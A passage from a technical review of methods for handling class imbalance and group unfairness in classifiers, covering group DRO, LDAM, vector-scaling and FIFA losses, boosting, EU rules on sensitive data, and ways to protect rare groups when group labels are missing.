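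If a network fits every training example, however, the loss is close to zero in every cell and there is no worst cell to work on. The researchers showed this with the celebrity photographs and with Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst cell of the test data:

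| Training | Celebrities, average loss | Celebrities, group DRO | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits everything | 41.1% | 41.1% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| With a strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| With early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

A network restrained from fitting all its training data will make errors on some of it. Training on the average loss concentrates those errors in the rare cells, while group DRO spreads them more evenly. Restraining the network without group DRO increased the error in the worst cell.

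Small cells also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each cell's loss, where n is the cell's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. With a strong penalty, this raised worst-cell accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Fixed cell weights worked fairly well on the two image datasets once the researchers had tuned the penalty and the stopping time. Worst-cell accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0% with fixed weights and 91.4% with group DRO. On the celebrity photographs, it was 83.3% with fixed weights and 88.9% with group DRO. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. The fixed weights seem to have made training emphasize one rare cell too much and others too little.

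### Margins that grow as a class gets rarer

A developer can also ask for a larger margin around rare examples. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, derive how large it should be for a model that fits all its training data. The main part of their upper bound on a class's test error is proportional to 1 / (γ√n), where γ is the class's margin and n its number of examples. For two classes that matter equally, the quantity to minimise is:

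1 / (γ₁√n₁) + 1 / (γ₂√n₂)

Shifting the boundary widens one margin and narrows the other by the same amount. The sum is smallest when γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, so each margin should be proportional to 1 / n^(1/4).

With 10,000 common examples and 100 rare ones, the fourth roots are 10 and 3.16, so the rare class should have 3.16 times the margin of the common one. If the two margins add up to 1, they are 0.76 and 0.24. These margins give a sum of 0.17 in the bound, compared with 0.22 for a boundary halfway between the classes. The exponent of 1/4 is uncertain because the bound may be loose. Cao and colleagues note that a tighter kind of bound would give an exponent of 1/3, which would raise the ratio to 4.64.

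Their loss, LDAM, builds the margin into training. If z is the model's score for each class and y is the correct class, the loss is:

−log [ e^(z_y − Δ_y) / (e^(z_y − Δ_y) + sum of e^(z_j) over the other classes) ], where Δ_y = C / n_y^(1/4)

Subtracting Δ from the correct class's score means the score has to be higher before the loss becomes small. The subtraction applies only during training.

If the scores could grow without limit, a fixed amount like Δ would lose its effect, as class weights lose theirs. Cao and colleagues prevent this by scaling the inputs and parameters of the network's last layer to a fixed length. They also found that class weights harmed the features the network learned early in training, so they recommend adding the weights only later, when the learning rate is lower.

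### Extending LDAM from classes to cells

Subramanian and colleagues added one of three terms to LDAM to make it account for groups.

**Cell weights** multiply the loss of each example by (1 − β) / (1 − β^N), where N is the size of its cell and β is 0.9999. An example from a cell of 100 then counts about 64 times as much as one from a cell of 10,000. With weights of 1/N, it would count 100 times as much.

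A second model, the **adversary**, is trained to predict a person's group from the main network's internal features. The main network's loss is the LDAM loss − λ × the adversary's loss, so it falls when the adversary's predictions get worse. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts.

**A group-matching penalty.** The loss is:

LDAM loss + ρ × sum over groups of ‖average output for the group − average output for everyone‖²

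They tested all three on the emoji tweets from the earlier experiment, in which race and class were strongly associated. Each entry gives the F-score, then the fairness score:

| Method | 70% of tweets happy | 90% of tweets happy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.83, 0.62 | 0.74, 0.70 |
| LDAM with cell weights | 0.82, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.84 |
| LDAM with an adversary | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.74, 0.82 |
| LDAM with the penalty | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.72, 0.85 |

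When 90% of the tweets were happy, the penalty raised the fairness score from 0.70 to 0.85 but lowered the F-score from 0.74 to 0.72. Cell weights were almost as fair and did not lower the F-score. The comparison depends partly on how the researchers chose the settings, because for each method they took the fairest version whose F-score at least matched that of an earlier fairness method (here 0.72). The penalty might have had a higher F-score if they had accepted slightly less fairness.

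Subramanian and colleagues say the penalty encourages equalized odds, but the formula compares groups' average outputs without regard to the true class. That is closer to demographic parity, which conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ as much as they do in these tweets. The conflict disappeared in another test, which had equal classes and no link between race and class in the test data. There, the penalty reached a fairness score of 0.93 and an F-score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 and 0.72 for the standard model. Cell weights reached only 0.67 for fairness, so their good result with 90% happy tweets may not carry over to other data.

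### The vector-scaling loss

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combined three ways of adjusting the loss. For two classes, with y equal to 1 or −1 and f(x) as the model's score, their vector-scaling loss is:

ω × log(1 + e^ι × e^(−Δ × y × f(x)))

Here ω is a weight, ι an additive term and Δ a multiplier on the score. (This Δ is different from LDAM's.) For class imbalance, each class has its own ω, ι and Δ. The version for group imbalance, called Group-VS, gives each cell its own values. A developer can use the same loss for both problems, and needs to know people's groups only during training.

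Their Theorem 1 describes what happens when a linear model can separate the training data and its parameters grow without limit. The boundary approaches that of a support vector machine in which:

margin of the rare class / margin of the common class = Δ of the common class / Δ of the rare class

The weights and the additive terms do not appear in the result. In the example with two points on a line, the effect of an additive term of ln(100) fades just as that of a weight of 100 does. But if Δ is 0.5 for the rare class and 1 for the common one, the boundary settles at −1/3 however large s becomes. The rare example is then 1.33 from the boundary, twice as far as the common one at 0.67. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) supports part of the theorem by proving that training with additive terms alone leads to the ordinary maximum-margin boundary.

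A small multiplier has the opposite effect at the start of training. When all scores are still zero, an example's pull on the model is proportional to:

ω × Δ × 1 / (1 + e^(−ι))

With ω at 1 and ι at 0, a rare example with Δ = 0.5 has a pull of 0.25 and a common example with Δ = 1 has a pull of 0.5. The rare class therefore starts at a disadvantage, even though it should end up with the larger margin. If the rare class makes up 10% of the data, one proposed value of ι is ln(10), or 2.3, which raises the rare example's pull to 0.45. The additive terms thus help early in training, before the multipliers help late in training.

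Experiments on photographs of ten kinds of object partly agreed with this. With multipliers alone, the network had fitted about 93% of its training images after 200 passes, and with additive terms as well it had fitted about 97%. After 300 passes, the two had almost the same balanced accuracy. The next table shows balanced accuracy in the main comparison, where the rarest class had a hundredth as many images as the most common one:

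| Loss | Class sizes fall gradually | Half the classes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Class weights | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| LDAM | 73.4% | 66.6% |
| LDAM with later class weights | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Additive terms only | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Multipliers only | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Vector-scaling (both) | 80.8% | 79.1% |

Additive terms alone did better than multipliers alone in both columns, which one would not expect from the theorem. These networks had probably not trained long enough for the theorem to apply. Combining the two gave only a small advantage, and the researchers chose the settings using the test images.

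### Two very different results on Waterbirds

Kini and colleagues tested Group-VS on Waterbirds, where a cell is a combination of bird and background. They trained for 300 passes and measured worst-cell accuracy at the end:

| Loss | Without group DRO | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (cross-entropy) | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive terms only | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multipliers only | 75.4% | 79.9% |
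| Group-VS (both) | 76.7% | 78.9% |

Multipliers clearly helped here, as the theorem predicts for long training. Group-VS was 1.5 points better than group DRO, but results varied by about two points between runs, so the two were roughly equal. Combining group DRO with multipliers gave the best results, with or without additive terms in the loss. For the same kind of bird, accuracy differed between backgrounds by an average of 25.3 points with the standard loss and 11.8 points with Group-VS and group DRO together.

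All of these accuracies are below the 88.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with plain cell weights, and well below their 91.4% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping time on validation data, while Kini and colleagues deliberately kept training and did not tune the settings of Group-VS. Multipliers are therefore most useful to developers who have a reason to train a network until it fits every training example. For others, cell weights with early stopping may protect the worst cell better.

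Waterbirds also contains no people. The researchers created its association between class and background, and a model should ignore it, whereas a difference in base rates between men and women may be real.

### FIFA: fairness that disappears on new data

A network can satisfy equalized odds on its training data and violate it badly on new people. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the celebrity photographs and found that the gap between training and test results was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for classification error. Classification error averages over everyone, while equalized odds gives blond men as much influence as any other cell.

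Their method extends the derivation behind LDAM. They minimise balanced error + α × unfairness, where unfairness is the difference in error between the two groups, added up over the classes. A difference between two error rates cannot be larger than their sum, so each cell's error bound can stand in for its contribution. For class i, with nᵢ examples divided into cells of size nᵢₐ, the terms in the upper bound add up to:

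(1 / γᵢ) × [1/√nᵢ + 2α × (sum over groups of 1/√nᵢₐ)]

The expression in square brackets takes the place of 1/√n in LDAM. Setting it equal to 1/√ñᵢ defines an adjusted sample size:

ñᵢ = 1 / [1/√nᵢ + 2α × (sum over groups of 1/√nᵢₐ)]²

The best margin for each class is then proportional to 1 / ñᵢ^(1/4). If α is 0, fairness has no effect on the margin, which is the same as LDAM's. If α is above 0, a class with one very small cell has a small adjusted size, even if the class as a whole is large.

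On the Adult dataset with α = 1, the adjusted sizes are 169 for high earners and 811 for low earners, so high earners should have 1.48 times the margin of low earners, compared with 1.34 times under LDAM. FIFA also adds a margin δ for the smaller group within each class, and the developer tunes its size. The full margin for an example in class i and group a is C / ñᵢ^(1/4) + δᵢₐ, where ñᵢ is the adjusted size of the class.

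FIFA changes only the loss, so a developer can combine it with other fairness methods. Deng and colleagues used it with a grid search that trains many models under different fairness penalties and picks the best. The table shows results for the celebrity photographs on test data, at three levels of unfairness that the search was told to tolerate. Each entry gives the violation of equalized odds, then the balanced error:

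| Tolerance | Standard loss | LDAM | FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.3%, 7.7% | 5.4%, 9.2% | 2.8%, 10.7% |
| 5% | 17.9%, 8.2% | 5.6%, 9.2% | 3.3%, 9.4% |
| 10% | 26.2%, 7.3% | 3.0%, 11.7% | 2.7%, 10.4% |

An earlier version of the paper by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reports that, at the 1% tolerance, the standard loss had a fairness violation of only 6.7% on the training data. FIFA reduced the violation on the test data from 20.3% to 2.8%, but balanced error rose from 7.7% to 10.7%. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the reduction in the violation came from levelling down.

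Most of the improvement came with LDAM, which doesn't take groups into account. The grid search was already enforcing equalized odds on the training data, and LDAM's larger margins for the rare class helped that fairness carry over to new images. In the tweet experiments, by contrast, nothing in class-weighted LDAM enforced fairness, and it was less fair than a standard model.

The adjusted sample size may have contributed little to FIFA's lead over LDAM. In the experiments on photographs, Deng and colleagues only tried values of α up to 0.01. With the Adult counts, α = 0.01 would raise the ratio of margins from 1.335 to 1.345. The extra margin for the smaller group more likely explains the improvement.

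On the Adult dataset, with logistic regression and a different search method, FIFA reduced the violation from 6.7% to 2.8% at the 1% tolerance. On the Dutch census data, it made almost no difference (4.4% and 4.35%). The results for all datasets are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the settings that did best on the test data, and FIFA had more settings to tune than the other losses.

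Later theory supports the emphasis on small cells. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) proves that replacing one training example can change the measured violation of equalized odds by at most 2 / (n + 2), where n is the size of the smallest cell. If that cell has 100 examples, replacing one can change the measurement by up to two percentage points, however large the rest of the dataset is.

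### AdaFair changes the weights in every round

Boosting gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi's *AdaFair* (2019) also raises weights to reduce unequal treatment of groups. After each round, it checks whether the combined models so far treat one group worse. If they find a smaller share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, for example, it gives high-earning women extra weight in the next round. Checking the combined models worked better than checking only the newest one.

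AdaFair deals with class imbalance mainly after training, by choosing how many of the simple models to keep. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022), an extended version of the AdaFair paper, explains that the method keeps the sequence of models with the lowest balanced error. Without this step, AdaFair still achieved parity between groups, but with low true positive rates, so it was fair partly because it missed positives in both groups.

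In the 2019 experiments on four datasets, AdaFair lost less accuracy than other fairness methods when classes were severely imbalanced. When the imbalance was extreme, it also did better than methods designed only for class imbalance. On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly even, it was about as fair as its competitors.

### Several groups at once

The methods so far mostly deal with one protected attribute, but a model can be fair by sex and by race and still be unfair to a group defined by both. Suppose the four groups have equal numbers of positives, and the model finds 80% of them among white men and Black women but 40% among white women and Black men. Its true positive rate is then 60% for men, women, white people and Black people.

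*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) found on four datasets that training for fairness on each attribute separately generally did poorly on combinations of attributes. The paper tested a method in which one algorithm trains the model and another searches for a subgroup the model treats unfairly. This method achieved fairness between subgroups without a steep rise in errors.

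In *Multi-fairness under class-imbalance*, Roy, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2021) extended boosting to several protected attributes. They observe that class imbalance is usually more severe within protected groups, as it is for women in the Adult dataset, so their measure of discrimination considers a person's class as well as their protected groups. They report better accuracy for protected groups in the rare class than earlier methods achieved.

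Adding attributes also leaves fewer examples in each cell. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) trains a model against an adversary and reports good results on data with very small subgroups. It suggests that future methods could first control unfairness for single attributes and simple combinations, because their estimates are more stable.

Group DRO can put nearly all the weight on one difficult cell, which is a particular problem when that cell is tiny. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes this happening on small datasets when the weights change quickly. The task was to diagnose disease from CT scans, with cells defined by diagnosis and sex, and one cell, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training examples. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the cells' weights back towards equality. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with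 Bilevel Optimization* (2026) also includes a setting that limits how far the weights can move from equality. Such limits keep a handful of scans from dominating training, but they also reduce the priority that group DRO gives to the worst cell.

### Recent work often covers only one of the two problems

Newer research on losses for rare classes often leaves out protected groups. Cortes, Mao and colleagues show in *Balancing the Scales* (2025) that class weights are not Bayes consistent, meaning that minimising the weighted loss may not produce the best possible classifier even with unlimited data. If "best" means the fewest errors overall, this matters less to a developer who will accept more errors to find rare positives. Cortes and colleagues propose a different loss with a separate margin for each class, and prove guarantees for it.

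*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses for recognising rare cell types. Averaged over nine settings, LDAM raised precision on the rare types by 2.6 points and recall by 4.0. Class weighting did slightly better, with gains of 3.1 and 5.4 points. Additive terms raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six, which suggests that they mostly moved the decision threshold. Class weighting is therefore still worth trying in a modern network, despite Byrd and Lipton's results.

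Group DRO has spread to tasks where the groups are not people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models that learn to solve problems, with prompts grouped by difficulty. A developer can assign prompts to these groups automatically, but for protected groups, someone has to record which group each person in the training data belongs to. Every method in this section that protects groups depends on such records, except LDAM, which gives limited help when another method is already enforcing fairness.

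## What can be done when group membership is not recorded?

Without group labels, a developer can balance the classes, choose models by their accuracy on the worst class, or try to infer hidden groups from a model's errors. These methods often raise accuracy on the rarest combinations of class and group, but none of them works on every dataset. Checking whether a protected group has benefited still requires knowing who belongs to it.

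Group labels are often missing because nobody asked for them, because people declined to answer, or because the law restricts their use.

### What EU law allows

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, forbids processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, as the guide *EU digital laws* explains. These categories include ethnic origin, health and political opinions, but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader exception, Article 4a. The change came into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

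Article 4a also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble points out that these can cause discrimination too, for example through tools that score applications for public permits. An organisation that relies on the exception must meet these conditions:

- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
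- The organisation secures the data, limits their reuse and controls who can see them.
- No other party gets access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

Article 4a allows the newly covered organisations to look for bias but does not require them to. In January, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that data processing for this purpose still be required to be strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text keeps that requirement.

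Whether developers can find and correct bias effectively without group labels is a legal question as well as a technical one, because under the first condition the exception would arguably not apply to those who can.

### Can class balancing replace group balancing?

Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In their hardest setting, the developer had no group labels, either for training or for choosing a model. The table shows accuracy on the worst cell for ordinary training and for two ways of balancing the classes:

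| Dataset | Ordinary training | Class resampling | Class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs (CelebA) | 57.6% | 74.1% | 69.6% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 41.7% | 74.3% | 73.7% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 70.0% | 71.9% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 63.2% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 59.9% | 64.3% | 63.6% |

Whether the worst cell lies in the rare class does not fully explain when class balancing helps. It helped on the celebrity photographs, where blond people are the rare class and blond men are the smallest cell. In Waterbirds, the smallest cell, waterbirds on land, is also in the rare class, but resampling made almost no difference.

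The earlier odds calculation for the Adult dataset suggests why. The next table shows two cells from each dataset that go against the association between class and attribute. It gives each cell's share of the examples with the same attribute, before and after class balancing. The counts come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Cell in the rare class | Cell in the common class |
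|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | Blond, among men: 2.0% → 10.6% | Not blond, among women: 75.8% → 35.4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds, among land backgrounds: 1.6% → 5.0% | Landbirds, among water backgrounds: 14.8% → 5.0% |
| Online comments | Toxic, among comments that mention no identity: 7.9% → 40.2% | Not toxic, among comments that mention an identity: 83.6% → 39.4% |

In the celebrity photographs, balancing the classes makes blond men easier to recognise, and women who are not blond remain common enough for the model to learn. On Waterbirds, it helps with waterbirds on land but makes landbirds on water just as unexpected as they are. The measurement is also noisy, since the result for ordinary training varied by 4.7 points between runs.

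After balancing, online comments that mention a religion or ethnic group, for example, are more likely to be toxic than not. The model may then flag harmless comments about those groups as toxic. Yang and colleagues divided the comments by eight identities, so this calculation is only a rough guide to their result. But milder class weighting, based on the square root of class size, reached 68.6%, which suggests full balancing went too far.

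A better rule is that class balancing helps if the worst cell is in the rare class and no cell in the common class becomes equally hard. This rule is harder to test on CheXpert, where the groups are combinations of race and sex. The gain there may not require class balancing, because *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.6% with ordinary training that lasted longer and varied the images more.

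### How class balancing can hurt rare groups

How a developer balances the classes also matters. LaBonte and colleagues compared discarding examples of the common class, sampling the rare class more often, and giving that class more weight.

Discarding examples to make the classes equal in size lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, so this leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Discarding helped on the celebrity photographs, where it kept all 1,387 blond men and removed only people who were not blond, a class with large and similar numbers of men and women.

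With extra sampling or extra weight, worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs and online comments fell during long training until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks memorised the few examples in the rarest cell, which were used repeatedly in training. Stopping training early appears to reduce the loss of accuracy.

They also tested a compromise that discards examples from the larger class until the class ratio is, say, 3 to 1, and then samples the classes equally often. This did better than all three other methods on Waterbirds and the online comments, with worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.6%. Discarding alone still worked best on the celebrity photographs, at 74.1%.

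A small cell in the common class does not explain every failure. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that discarding examples from the common class lowered worst-group accuracy on the online comments from 61.3% to 51.2%. Yet dividing these comments only by whether they mention an identity puts 90,337 examples in the smaller cell of the common class.

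### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on validation data, which they set aside for this purpose. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for this choice than for training. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on four datasets. The table gives average worst-group accuracy when they chose by that measure, which requires group labels, and when they chose by overall accuracy:

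| Training method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Discarding to equalise classes | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Resampling to equalise classes | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Discarding to equalise cells | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Resampling to equalise cells | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Class resampling with group labels only in the validation data reached 76.2%, almost eight points better than any method that used group labels only in training. Validation sets are also much smaller than training sets. The celebrity dataset has 19,867 validation photographs and 162,770 training photographs, so labelling the validation set would take about an eighth as much work as labelling the training set.

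Without any group labels, the best substitute may be accuracy on the worst class. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with an oracle that always picked the point with the highest worst-group accuracy. On average over six datasets, these rules lost the following:

| Rule for choosing | Loss compared with the oracle |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points |
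| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 points |
| Highest AUC | 8.4 points |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 points |

On CheXpert, choosing by worst-class accuracy lost only 0.4 points, while choosing by overall accuracy lost 30.9. LaBonte and colleagues also found support for the rule when they compared balancing methods on three datasets. On each one, choosing by worst-class accuracy led to the same method as choosing by worst-group accuracy.

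The rule did less well on the celebrity photographs, where it lost 5.0 points. Men make up only 5.7% of the blond people, so the class average can be high even when results for them are poor. If a model recognised 90% of blond women and 50% of blond men, its accuracy on the blond class would still be 87.7%.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on the class where precision was worst, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of that class were false alarms.

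### Inferring groups from errors or clusters

Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method by Evan Liu and colleagues, treats a model's mistakes as a stand-in for group labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Train an ordinary model briefly, so that it relies on the easiest pattern, such as the background of a photograph.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on data in which those examples appear several times.

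Suppose the first model misclassifies exactly the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water in the Waterbirds dataset. If each of these images appears 19 times in the new data, there are 1,064 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water, and 3,498 landbirds on land and 3,496 on water. This almost removes the association between bird type and background without requiring any background labels.

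In practice, JTT seems to need group labels to choose its settings. With labelled validation data, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% on the celebrity photographs. Without labels, Yang and colleagues measured 48.3%, below the 57.6% for ordinary training. Over all 12 datasets, JTT averaged 60.1%, hardly better than ordinary training and four points worse than class resampling.

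With data about people, selecting the examples a model misclassifies may pick out the rare class instead of the rare group. The invented model for the Adult dataset makes about 7,500 errors. High-earning women account for 13% of them, well above their 3.6% share of the data, but high-earning men account for 53%. Repeating the misclassified examples would therefore mostly add high-earning men.

Fair Class Balancing, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses clusters of similar people in place of recorded groups. How well clusters can replace groups depends on how closely the two match. Suppose a developer divides the Adult dataset into two clusters and equalises the income classes within each. The table assumes that high and low earners of the same sex are equally likely to land in a given cluster:

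| How the clusters relate to sex | Base rates afterwards (men, women) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 58.1%, 28.1% | 30.0 points |
| 80% of men in one, 80% of women in the other | 56.5%, 34.5% | 22.0 points |
| 90% of men in one, 90% of women in the other | 54.6%, 40.5% | 14.1 points |
| Exact match | 50%, 50% | 0 |

In the original data, the base rates differ by 19.5 points. A correction based on clusters that match sex for 80% of people would still widen this gap.

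### Newer methods

Several newer methods take a trained network and retrain only its last layer, which turns the learned features into a prediction. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) do this with equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class. High-loss examples more often come from rare cells, so the selection is more balanced by group than the original data.

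One method chooses the number of examples by dividing other held-out data into artificial groups based on a model's predictions, then keeping the version that does best on the worst artificial group. The artificial groups only partly match the real ones. On datasets with spurious correlations, the rare group's share differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two artificial groups in a class.

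Ghaznavi and colleagues also tested images with two misleading features, colour and style, and provided group labels only for style. Methods that relied less on those labels did better at ignoring both features. A company that records sex but not ethnicity could have a similar problem if correcting for sex doesn't stop the model from relying on ethnicity.

To and colleagues replace the last layer with 15 simple classifiers. Each has one reference point per class and assigns an example to the class whose point is nearest. They train each classifier on a different class-balanced sample and penalise reference points that resemble earlier ones for the same class, hoping that different classifiers will suit different hidden groups. Without group labels in the retraining data, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 84.6% on the celebrity photographs and from 77.9% to 94.1% on Waterbirds,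 but lowered it from 69.4% to 68.9% on the online comments. To and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so these results may still have depended on group labels.

The Waterbirds results for both methods are probably better than they would be on ordinary data. Both methods retrain the last layer on validation photographs, and the dataset's creators put half of each kind of bird in those photographs on each background. The validation photographs therefore lack the association that the methods are supposed to overcome. The celebrity photographs are a fairer test, because blond men are as rare in the validation data as in the training data. Group labels still raised To and colleagues' result there from 84.6% to 90.3%.

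*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) infers groups from how a fully trained model responds to altered inputs. Rebalancing with these groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one run on one dataset, without a comparison to similar methods.

### What only group labels can show

The accuracy on a class is an average over the groups in it, so accuracy on the worst cell can't be higher than on the worst class, but it can be much lower. The invented Adult model finds 6,747 of the 11,687 high earners, or 57.7%. If nobody's sex were recorded, we couldn't tell from this total whether the model had found every high-earning woman and half of the high-earning men, or none of the women and 68% of the men.

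A developer who knows a group's size can use the model's total errors to calculate an upper limit on the group's error rate, but the limit is weak for small groups. Even if all of that model's roughly 7,500 errors concerned women, the error rate among the 16,192 women would be 46%, but the rate among the 1,769 high-earning women could be 100%. CVaR DRO, a training method that concentrates on the examples with the highest losses, is designed to lower such limits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, its average worst-group accuracy was 57.8%, two percentage points below that of ordinary training.

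The hidden groups that a method finds may also be unrelated to protected groups. To and colleagues had ChatGPT examine the Waterbirds photographs closest to each reference point, and it found common themes such as habitat and pose. In a dataset of people, the equivalent might be occupation or region. Helping those groups could be worthwhile, but it would not show that the model treats women or an ethnic minority fairly.

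Inferred groups can be accurate enough for training but too inaccurate for an audit. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* flagged about twice as many examples as the rare cells contained. Giving extra weight to the common examples flagged by mistake did little harm in training. But in an audit, if half the people flagged as belonging to a minority were not members, the error rate among them would be a poor estimate of the minority's error rate.

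A developer who can collect some group labels should therefore start with the data used to choose and test the model. Comparing true positive rates requires group labels only for actual positives, whom the class labels already identify. If a minority makes up 10% of the positives, asking 250 positives about their group would find about 25 minority positives. The earlier check of a minimum true positive rate needed a random sample of about 12,500 people to find that many. The smaller sample should also make it easier to meet Article 4a's test of strict necessity. But people who agree to state their ethnicity may differ from those who refuse, so the measured rate may not hold for the whole group.

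## Are class imbalance and group unfairness the same problem?

Class imbalance and group unfairness are different problems that overlap. A model can fail a rare group for some of the same reasons that it fails a rare class, and one formula and one training goal can cover both. But a model can also treat a large group unfairly, or treat groups unequally even after a developer has balanced the data. People also have claims to fair treatment that a class such as "fraud" does not have.

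### "Two sides of the same coin"

Dablain and colleagues call unfairness and class imbalance "two sides of the same coin", by which they mean that the two usually occur together. A model may discriminate because it uses sensitive information such as a person's sex, but the affected groups are often also under-represented in the data, which makes them "akin to minority classes". Dablain and colleagues conclude that considering only one type of bias oversimplifies the problem.

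They claim that anyone working on fairness between protected groups "will always face some kind of imbalance". This is nearly true of real datasets if any difference in size between cells counts as imbalance, but then it means little more than that groups differ in size or base rate. Their weaker claim, that the two fields complement each other, is easier to defend.

Their evidence is that all three of their datasets have unequal classes and unequal groups, and that Fair Oversampling usually made models both fairer and better at finding the rare class. But Fair Oversampling equalises the classes and the base rates at the same time, so its success cannot show that class imbalance and group unfairness are one problem. SMOTE, which equalises only the classes, widened the gap between men and women on Adult.

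*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* calls class imbalance a frequent technical cause of unfairness in lending models. But its example is a model that predicts nobody will default, and a lender who followed that model's predictions would approve every applicant from every group.

### One training goal and one formula

Yang and colleagues make a stronger, formal case for treating the two as one problem. They take the goal of group DRO, to minimise the loss on the worst-off subpopulation, and apply it to any division of the data. This is a goal for imbalanced learning if the subpopulations are classes, and the fairness standard called minimax fairness if they are protected groups. Kini and colleagues similarly use one loss for classes and groups "in a unifying way".

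The formula from Yang and colleagues that splits a prediction into factors goes further, because it shows where each imbalance enters. It starts from Bayes' theorem, P(y given x) = [P(x given y) / P(x)] × P(y). Replacing x with core features and an attribute, and splitting each joint probability in two, gives a core term, an attribute term and a class term:

P(y given x) = [P(core given y) / P(core)] × [P(a given y, core) / P(a given core)] × P(y)

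Suppose a model for the Adult dataset uses only a person's sex, so there is no core term. Women are 15.1% of high earners and 33.2% of the dataset, so the attribute term for a woman is 0.457. The class term is 23.9%, the share of high earners, so a woman's probability of being a high earner is 0.457 × 23.9%, or 10.9%. For a man, the attribute term is 1.27 and the probability is 30.4%. Class imbalance lowers both probabilities, while the class-group association lowers the woman's further and raises the man's.

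Yang and colleagues use the formula to define four basic types of shift between the training data and the setting where people use the model:

| Type | In the training data | Where people use the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is unusually common within one class | No such link | Too much confidence in that class when the attribute is present |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much rarer than another within a class | Both are equally common | Too little confidence for the rare value |
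| Class imbalance | One class is much more common | The classes are equally common | Too much confidence in the common class |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attribute values are absent | They are present | The model has to rely on core features |

To use the formula, a developer must be able to tell core features from attributes. That is easy with a bird and its background, but harder with a job applicant's career break, which may be relevant to skill and also reveal the applicant's sex. When there are several attributes, Yang and colleagues assume they are independent and give each its own term, so the formula would miss a disadvantage that affects Black women but not white women or Black men.

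### When does a group's size matter?

A rare class always has a low P(y), but the effect listed for attribute imbalance doesn't follow from rarity alone. If women are 10% of every class, their attribute term is 1. It falls below 1 only if women are rarer in one class than in another, which means gender and class are associated.

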